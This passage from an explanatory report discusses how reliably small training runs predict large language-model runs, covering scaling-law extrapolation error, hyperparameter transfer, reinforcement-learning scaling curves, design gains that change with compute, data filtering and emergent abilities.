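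### How extrapolation magnifies small errors

The test at 268 million parameters was only eight times the size of the largest model used for the fit, or 64 times its compute. Lourie and colleagues show why going much further is harder. Suppose a researcher knows the irreducible loss and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the reducible loss at *K* sizes. Let *u*<sub>*j*</sub> be the logarithm of size *j*, *ū* the average of these logarithms, and *u*<sub>★</sub> the logarithm of the target size. An error in the measurement at size *j* then carries over to the forecast multiplied by

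1/*K* + (*u*<sub>★</sub> − *ū*)(*u*<sub>*j*</sub> − *ū*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub>(*u*<sub>*k*</sub> − *ū*)².

When the forecast is based on the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, a reducible loss that is 1% too high at 34 million makes the forecast 1.6% too high at 268 million and about 5% too high at a trillion.

Real forecasts are less certain than this because researchers have to estimate the irreducible loss from the same runs. Lourie's team fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs. The curves lay close together within the range of the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly, and so did their forecasts for very large models.

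An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let *C* be compute in units of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and compare two laws:

- law A: *L* = 1.7 + 2.3*C*<sup>−0.10</sup>
- law B: *L* = 1.9 + 2.1*C*<sup>−0.1125</sup>

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss under law A | Loss under law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0.00 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.527 | 3.521 | 0.01 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.151 | 3.151 | 0.00 |
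| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.616 | 2.645 | 0.03 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.278 | 2.344 | 0.07 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.065 | 2.164 | 0.10 |

From 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the losses predicted by the two laws differ by less than 0.01, so a team whose measurements are off by that much can't tell which law is right. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the predictions differ by 0.10. Under law A, a run would need only about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or one-eleventh of the compute, to reach the loss that law B predicts for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

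How much harm this does depends on the decision. If A and B are two possible fits for the same design, the team will be unsure how good its model will be, but it may have no other design to choose. If they are the true laws of two different designs, the team can't tell from the small runs which is better, and picking the wrong one wastes more than nine tenths of its compute.

The team can learn more without a frontier-scale run, however. A run of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would show a difference of 0.03. At the price given earlier for Lin and colleagues' small run, it would cost about $10,000, a ten-thousandth of the price of the run at 10<sup>25</sup>. Each larger run rules out some of the laws that fitted the smaller ones. The team must still assume that the same law holds beyond its largest run.

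The same difficulty arose when Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a real design question. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. The original transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, placed these layers after each processing step ("post-norm"). Later versions placed them before each step ("pre-norm"), and researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. As late as 2019, one study found that post-norm was better for translation between languages with plenty of training data.

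Lourie's team trained pre-norm and post-norm designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and pre-norm scaled better over the range tested. Pre-norm stayed ahead beyond that range when the team assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs, but when the team let each have its own, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm came out ahead.

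The team favoured pre-norm, which agrees with current practice. It gave more weight to results within the range of the data and to ease of tuning than to the long extrapolation. That weighting is sensible, but the team already knew the accepted answer. Repeating the experiment on a question that large runs haven't yet settled would be more persuasive.

A team also can't use this approach to choose a data mixture, which is among the most expensive decisions. The approach compares designs by their loss, and loss tracks a model's abilities only while the training data stays the same. Lourie's team says that research on data probably needs different techniques.

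### Carrying hyperparameters over to a large model

A team that has tuned its small models still has to choose settings for the large one, where it can't afford to try hundreds of configurations. It can work out those settings from small runs in two main ways.

One method is maximal update parametrization, which Yang and colleagues developed. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider. Each output of a layer adds up contributions from many parameters, so changing them all by the same amount changes the output more in a wider layer. The method adjusts the parameters' starting values and learning rates in different parts of the network according to width, so that one update changes the outputs by a similar amount at any width. The best learning rate for a narrow model is then close to the best for a wide one.

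*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's best-known result. Yang's team tuned a model of about 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, which added roughly 7% to the compute. But the method requires altering the network and doesn't cover changes in the amount of training text. Large runs usually have far more text as well as wider layers.

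The other way is to fit a formula to the best settings themselves. Step Law, which Li and colleagues published in 2025 after about 3,700 runs, is a prominent example:

learning rate = 1.79 *p*<sup>−0.713</sup> *d*<sup>0.307</sup>
batch size (in tokens) = 0.58 *d*<sup>0.571</sup>

By this rule, a team that doubles the number of parameters should lower the learning rate by 39%. If it doubles the amount of text, it should raise the learning rate by 24% and the batch size by 49%. For models of 59 million to a billion parameters, the recommended settings gave losses within 0.1% of the best an exhaustive search found.

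Romanyukov and colleagues tested Step Law on much smaller models, most with 255,000 to 2 million parameters. Its learning rates were too high by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6, with a median of 4. A formula of the same shape fitted their 815 main runs fairly well, but with different constants. The exponent for parameters was −0.508 instead of −0.713, and the exponent for batch size was 0.931 instead of 0.571. Scale may not be the only reason, because the team also trained on simple synthetic stories and used a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Li's team.

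A frontier developer would extrapolate in the other direction, from a billion parameters to perhaps a trillion. Tests on tiny models can't show how well Step Law would do there. But over a thousandfold change in size, the difference between the two exponents for parameters, 0.713 and 0.508, changes the learning rate by a factor of four, so even a modest drift in the exponent would matter.

Large models may be less sensitive to such mistakes. Lourie and colleagues found that sensitivity to hyperparameters fell steadily as models grew, up to the largest they trained, and they think this is why several transfer methods work reasonably well. If the trend continues, a moderately wrong learning rate will do little harm in a large run. But their largest model had 268 million parameters and used less than 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly 30 million times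 as much.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The forecasts so far concern pretraining. Until 2025 researchers had little comparable work on reinforcement learning for language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the first large study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out mathematics problems that the model gets right, and described how it rises with compute *C*:

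*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>).

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped because the pass rate improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

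The team fitted this curve to the early part of a run and forecast the rest. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it used the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the pass rate at 100,000. For a larger model, it used the results up to 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast the pass rate at 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, which roughly indicates the smallest difference the method can detect.

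Some changes to the method had a much larger effect than that. With the baseline method, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The team also found that a method could do better early on and worse later, and that they could often see this from the fitted curves before the run ended.

Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its own beginning, with the model and data held fixed, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models. A team can use Khatri and colleagues' method to decide whether to continue a run or to compare two training methods from partial runs, but it has to start training at full model size to get data for the fit.

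Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did forecast from smaller models to a larger one. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on mathematics problems and found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of compute rose. The slope was steeper for larger models, but it levelled off:

*k*(*p*) = *K*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*),

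where *K*<sub>max</sub> is the steepest slope possible and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the size at which a model has half of it. The team fitted this formula to models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted how fast a 72-billion-parameter model would improve. The same formulas also fitted models from Meta's Llama 3 family. This is closer to what a developer needs, though the largest model was only 2.25 times the size of the next largest. The gains hardly carried over to tests of code and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles, so a forecast for mathematics gives little idea of the model's other skills.

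Settings can carry over in reinforcement learning too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size, batch size and learning rate for agents learning to play a game all followed power laws in compute. A run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP planned with these power laws set a record of 54.0% on the game benchmark Craftax.

In reinforcement learning, different formulas can also fit the early results equally well. Some researchers forecast with the S-shaped curve, and others with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics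 stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. The team could not have worked out from the early fits which formula to use for which run. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to this near-doubling of compute, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

Developers increase reinforcement-learning compute by far more than twofold. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold, with a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok 4. A team planning another tenfold increase would have to extrapolate well beyond what Khatri's or Cheng's team tested. If it waited until it needed to extrapolate only twofold, it would already have used half the run's compute.

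## Design changes whose benefit depends on scale

A scaling law forecasts the loss of one design. A team choosing between two designs also needs to know how much the better one would save at the size of the planned run, which may differ from what it saved in small runs.

### The gain as a function of compute

Researchers measure the benefit of a design change by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the change cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. They often give a single number for each change, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). A run with the new design and *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP does as well as a run with the old design and *C* FLOP, so the new design is worse when *f*(*C*) is below 1.

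Scaling laws determine the shape of this function. If the reducible loss is *aC*<sup>−α</sup> for the old design and *bC*<sup>−β</sup> for the new one, and both have the same irreducible loss, then

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)<sup>1/β</sup> *C*<sup>1−α/β</sup>.

The gain is constant if the two exponents are equal. It grows if the new design's loss falls faster with compute (β > α), and shrinks if it falls more slowly.

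If the gain *f*(*C*) is constant, one test at any size is enough. If it grows with scale and is already above 1 in small runs, the team adopts the change and gains more than it expected. Serious mistakes happen when *f*(*C*) crosses 1 between the small runs and the large one. The team adopts a harmful change if the gain falls below 1, and has already discarded a useful one if it rises above 1.

Take *f*(*C*) = 1.4 × (*C*/10<sup>19</sup>)<sup>−0.03</sup> as an example of a shrinking gain.

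| Old design's compute (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the new design needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.61 | 62% |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.40 | 71% |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.22 | 82% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.06 | 94% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.92 | 108% |

The change stops saving compute at about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In a run of 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the higher of the two estimates for GPT-4.5, the new design would need 19% more compute than the old one. That would add more than $75 million to the price of a run that would otherwise cost about $400 million.

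A team that measures the gain at several sizes may be able to predict the decline, but extrapolation magnifies measurement errors, as it does in forecasts of loss. If measurements at 10<sup>17</sup>, 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP are each typically off by 3%, the forecast for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is typically off by 16%, and the team can't tell whether the gain there is 0.92 or 1.07.

Even 3% is a demanding standard. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that loss falls very slowly with compute, so a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that rate, the team would have to measure a loss of 3.3 to within about 0.005.

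### Gains that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a design and leave the rest unchanged. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing post-norm with pre-norm gave an efficiency gain of 1.87×. Replacing an older optimizer with AdamW gave 1.67×, a newer way of representing each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer) gave 1.17×.

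Such changes helped less in combination than these figures suggest. The team built a "retro" transformer with four parts changed back to older versions. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern design would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the actual figure was only 1.33. A large run that combines many changes can therefore fall short of its predicted gain even if none of the changes depends on scale, because the team tested them separately.

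The changes whose gain seemed constant had a combined gain of less than tenfold. The team found a much larger effect when it compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. The LSTM's reducible loss fell as *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> and the transformer's as *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>, so the gain grows as *C*<sup>0.28</sup> and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

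The team then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, its figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer gave a 352-fold gain, switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's gave another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, so the team compared their logarithms. On that measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

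The switch between the two rules shows how misleading a single test can be. According to the team's formula, Hoffmann's rule has a gain of about 2.6 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, almost none at 10<sup>19</sup> and about 7 at 10<sup>23</sup>. A developer who compared the rules only at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP would have concluded that the choice didn't matter. (The formula assumes that Hoffmann's scaling law is exactly right at every size.)

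The 88% figure is extrapolated from very small models. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and the team extrapolated to about 65,000 times that compute. When it increased or decreased the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The team also says that better tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent, which is a serious possibility given how much tuning small models need.

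Some independent evidence supports the first part of the extrapolation. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 20 to 50 at around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and the fitted curves give roughly 50. But 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP is much closer to the measured range than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is. An analyst writing in Epoch AI's newsletter criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and argued that better training data, which the study didn't test, may explain much of the progress.

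Experiments on small models can't establish that a gain is constant, either. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089 and the modern one 0.093, which the team reasonably treats as nearly identical. But if the difference is real, the gain grows by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would grow about 2.5-fold between the team's largest run and Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

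The benefit of mixture-of-experts designs, which contain many sub-networks but pass each token through only a few, may depend on scale. The study took a constant gain of 2 from earlier papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work that puts the gain at 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or even 20 at 10<sup>20</sup>, and finds that it keeps growing with compute. These two figures disagree widely, but both suggest that researchers mistook a growing gain for a constant one.

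### Do new optimizers lose their advantage?

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Several newer optimizers, including Muon and Soap, treat the parameters of each layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each parameter separately. Their developers have claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change noticeably improved the loss. No optimizer achieved a speedup of more than about 1.4 times over well-tuned AdamW, and the best optimizers' speedup fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 of the runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at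 7 billion parameters.

Many of the larger claims for new optimizers were wrong even for small models. Several earlier papers had compared their new optimizer with AdamW at a learning rate taken from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast. Some papers had also compared models partway through training, although the ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end. An idea that seems to fail at scale may therefore not have worked on small models either.

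Qiu and colleagues dispute the finding that the advantage shrinks. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and used maximal update parametrization to carry the learning rate over to larger models. They also reduced weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, in proportion to the network's width. With both rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer called Shampoo kept a gain of around 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when the team left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as the models grew. It fell below 1.1 at the largest size when they gave Muon a scaling rule that works well for AdamW.

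Qiu and colleagues have the stronger evidence about what Muon can do. They checked that doubling or halving the larger models' learning rate or weight decay brought no improvement. Wen's team chose its settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a fitted formula, and tested the formula at that size only for AdamW. But the set-ups also differed. Qiu's team used smaller batches and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen's team used up to eight times as many tokens. The dispute is over a difference of only about 1% in the loss.

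A third comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), agrees with Qiu's. Muon got worse as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon did well in every setting. In the same study, optimizers that use only the sign of each update could beat AdamW when batches were large enough, but this advantage disappeared once the model reached 720 million parameters.

If Qiu's team is right, Muon's gain fell mostly because researchers scaled its settings badly. A system trained on thousands of such runs would learn to reject Muon for large models. Avoiding this error would require records that include the settings, and some runs in which researchers scaled them properly.

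Large runs haven't settled how much compute the Muon optimizer saves. Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, but this shows only that such an optimizer can work at that size.

### Data filters that stop helping

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect and train on the part they consider best. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that this filtering helps when compute is limited and hurts when it is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text until further repetition stopped helping or they reached their compute limit.

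The unfiltered text gave the worst results of all six versions with little compute and the best with the most compute. A model needed about 330 million parameters for the unfiltered text to give the best results. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions, even with 100 billion training tokens in total.

Part of the reason is that a strict filter leaves too little text for a long run, which has to repeat it many times. Large models also seem to be better at learning from poor text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, the smallest model got worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually got better, unless they added eight times as much scrambled text as original text.

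*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an earlier study of models trained on images and captions, found a similar reversal. A popular filter that keeps about 10% of the data helped at low compute, but its advantage shrank as compute grew, and it eventually made the models worse.

These small experiments reproduced the data repetition that happens in large runs because the researchers shrank the supply of data along with the compute. A team could do the same with the collection of mathematics described earlier, which a large run would repeat seven and a half times. If the team cut the collection to about 53 million tokens, a small run that draws 0.4 billion tokens from it would repeat it just as often. A team can therefore test repetition without a frontier-scale run, as long as it reproduces the repetition and uses a model big enough to respond as a large one would. The failure of the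 15-million-parameter model shows that a small model may not be big enough.

The reversal is probably still far off for frontier models. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the compute at which unfiltered text overtakes text passed through a common filter. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, close to the whole of Common Crawl before 2023, the formula gives about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, some 2,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute. This figure is extrapolated from a pool 24,000 times smaller, so it is too uncertain to plan a run around. But today's filters may stop being useful as compute grows, and a developer can test looser ones as it scales up.

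### Whether the largest advances needed large runs

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, that small experiments miss the advances that matter most. In the work behind the essay, Josephson, Sanderson and others divided algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a run is large. Josephson credits compute-dependent advances, mainly the transformer and its descendants, with perhaps 99% of all gains so far. If the biggest improvements show their value only in large runs, AI systems that do research with a fixed stock of chips will struggle to find them.

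Critics reply that the essay's main examples all began in small experiments. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention each first appeared at about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, less than half the compute of the small run that Lin and colleagues describe. Larger experiments probably contributed to later versions. But the critics say a small experiment is useful to a researcher deciding what to adopt if it can identify an improvement, even if the benefit is smaller at that scale.

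The LSTM comparison supports the critics on the transformer. The gain was already about 8 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in those first experiments. A team that saw only this result would have correctly chosen the transformer, though it would have greatly underestimated the eventual advantage. Most of the benefit did arrive with scale, as Josephson says, but that doesn't mean researchers needed large runs to discover it.

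Multi-query attention is a weaker example for Josephson than it seems. The team's experiments used a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of about 3.5, while multi-query attention gave no gain in training. But multi-query attention is meant to save memory when a model produces text, so a test of training loss wouldn't show its benefit at any model size.

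Researchers can work out that benefit without training anything. While it produces text, a transformer stores two lists of numbers for every token in each of its attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. A model with 96 layers, 96 heads per layer, 128 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number needs

2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 ≈ 4.7 million bytes

for each token, or about 47 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. Multi-query attention makes all the heads in a layer share the same two lists, which cuts this to about half a gigabyte. A team would still have to test whether sharing makes the model worse, but it could predict the saving for a model of any size.

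Mixture-of-experts gives Josephson more support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* relied on published figures for this design because such models are hard to build and measure at small scale. The network must learn to spread tokens evenly among its sub-networks, and a poor result may mean only that it hasn't learned to do so. Someone evidently showed the idea's promise in a fairly small run, but a less persistent team might have given up.

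The essay's experiments can't settle the matter because they included neither the transformer nor mixture-of-experts. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relies partly on published literature rather than on tests at several sizes. The critics' examples are also a biased sample, since the biggest advances are probably the easiest to notice in a small run. They therefore provide little evidence about the many changes worth 10% or 20% that developers also depend on.

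The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Josephson accepts that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips are probably enough for researchers to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier-scale runs. But he argues that a leading company's "small" experiments would have been enormous a few years ago. Likewise, the transformer's first runs used a far larger share of the record compute in 2017 than they would of today's record.

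That leaves a disagreement about how large the experiments need to be. Josephson's example of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that they can be much smaller than the largest runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Josephson says the changes that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. If so, a company with much less compute than its rivals still found or refined them.

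Larger experiments also reduce the judgment a researcher needs. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly implemented one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would still be obvious. At small scale, a careless implementation or a well-tuned rival can hide a real gain. Good judgment is most valuable for ideas that show almost no gain in the runs a team can afford.

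The hardest ideas to find are those that hurt small runs but help large ones, because researchers seldom keep testing an idea after it fails. Training on unfiltered text appears to be such an idea. A team that tried it once on a 15-million-parameter model would have rejected it. Mohri and colleagues found that it could help because they had a reason to expect a reversal and kept increasing model size and training time until they saw one.

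## Capabilities that small runs do not show

Like unfiltered text, instruction tuning (fine-tuning, or further training, on example tasks phrased as instructions) has hurt small models and helped large ones. In one study, it made language models of up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only at around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute, although other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. Most concern what a model can do, which matters more to a developer than the model's loss.

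Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tests of such an ability typically stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise well above it.

| Capability | Model | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
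| Truthful answers (the TruthfulQA test) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (the Word in Context test) | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

GPT-3's score on the Word in Context test misled some very good researchers. GPT-3 was one of the largest training runs of its day, but it did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suspected the design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that works in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the left-to-right design and about eight times the compute.

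A capability can be missing from small runs for different reasons. The test may hide gradual progress. Small models may really lack the capability but contain clues to when it will appear, which researchers can find with enough effort. Or there may be no known way to predict the capability from measurements of small models.

### Progress that the scoring hides

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and the test gives credit only when all *L* steps are right. The expected score is then *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. Even if *p* rises smoothly as models grow, the score can stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes before it climbs. The numbers for ten steps and 200 test problems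 are as follows.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Problems solved out of 200, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 70 |

The success rate per step rises by the same amount from each row to the next. But a model that gets half the steps right has an 82% chance of solving none of the 200 problems, so a researcher who looks only at the score sees no ability in the smallest model and a great deal in the largest.

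Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. The team also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under just two metrics. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

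When coarse scoring hides a capability in small models, a finer measurement reveals it. Researchers can give partial credit, record the probability of the right answer, or let the model try many times. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a version of the last approach that makes the chance of solving each problem predictable from small models. Repeated attempts take a lot of compute on long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time needs about a thousand attempts per success on a ten-step task and about a million on a twenty-step one.

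Researchers who use these methods must already have chosen the task and be able to recognise a correct answer. For partial credit, they must also recognise correct steps. They must then convert the finer measurement back into the score they care about, which magnifies errors. If they forecast that a large model will get 90% of steps right, give or take 5 points, its score on the ten-step task could be from 20% to 60%.

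An AI system that learns from small runs needs detailed records of them. If the records hold only final scores, a model that is halfway to success looks the same as one that has learned nothing.

### Jumps that remain under finer metrics

Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they gave the right answers steadily higher probability, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would rise. They also doubted that a lack of partial credit could explain every jump, because some occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward.

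The jump sometimes remains under a stricter test, in which researchers measure the probability of the correct option. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested versions saved during training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, both accuracy and the probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that the jump remained under a probability-based metric on MMLU and a test of common sense.

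The Brier score, another continuous metric, did improve before the loss reached 2.2 in Du's experiments. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. This weakens one of Schaeffer's tests, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

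Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All 28 stayed close to chance on the two exams and on two sets of school mathematics problems. A team with only those results would have had plenty of data but no sign on these tests that a jump was coming.

### Loss as a guide to capability

Du's experiments also suggest a way to forecast some jumps. Models of different sizes did equally well on all 12 tests when they had the same loss. A developer who can forecast a large run's loss with a scaling law can therefore estimate its score from earlier models that reached that loss. If no model has yet shown a capability, the developer doesn't know the loss at which it will appear. Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 in their experiments only by training models whose loss fell below it, and that figure applies only to their data, tokenizer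 and architecture.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which changes break the link. Using more than 6,000 saved models, they compared each model's loss on general text, *L*<sub>text</sub>, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, *L*<sub>test</sub>. The two followed

*L*<sub>test</sub> = *K*(*L*<sub>text</sub> − *E*<sub>text</sub>)<sup>κ</sup> + *E*<sub>test</sub>,

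where *E*<sub>text</sub> and *E*<sub>test</sub> are the irreducible losses on each, and *K* and κ are constants. Model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly moved this curve. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had only a slight effect. A change in the training data moved it a great deal. So two models with equal loss have roughly equal capabilities if they learned from the same data. Lourie and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss), and they relied on it when they compared pre-norm with post-norm by loss alone.

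The correspondence is very useful for choosing an architecture, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Mayilvahanan's team measured the loss on correct answers, not the number of correct answers. A Mamba model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, though the formula fit its loss on them as well as it did on other tests. A released model has also gone through post-training, which can bring out abilities that the pretrained model didn't show. Models trained with similar compute differ widely after post-training, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the best score attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average.

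### Why a change of data breaks the link

Loss is an average over every token in the text, while a capability may depend on a small part of it. Suppose data mixture A contains little mathematics and mixture B contains a lot. A model trained on A has a loss of 2.00 on ordinary text and 1.60 on mathematics, and a model trained on B has 2.02 on ordinary text and 1.22 on mathematics. How their average losses compare depends on how much mathematics is in the evaluation text.

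| Share of mathematics in the comparison text | Loss with mixture A | Loss with mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 5% | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.62 |

The two models look identical with 5% mathematics, although the second is far better at mathematics, and the first looks better with no mathematics at all. This problem mostly goes away when the data stay the same, because models with the same average loss tend to have learned each part of the data about equally well.

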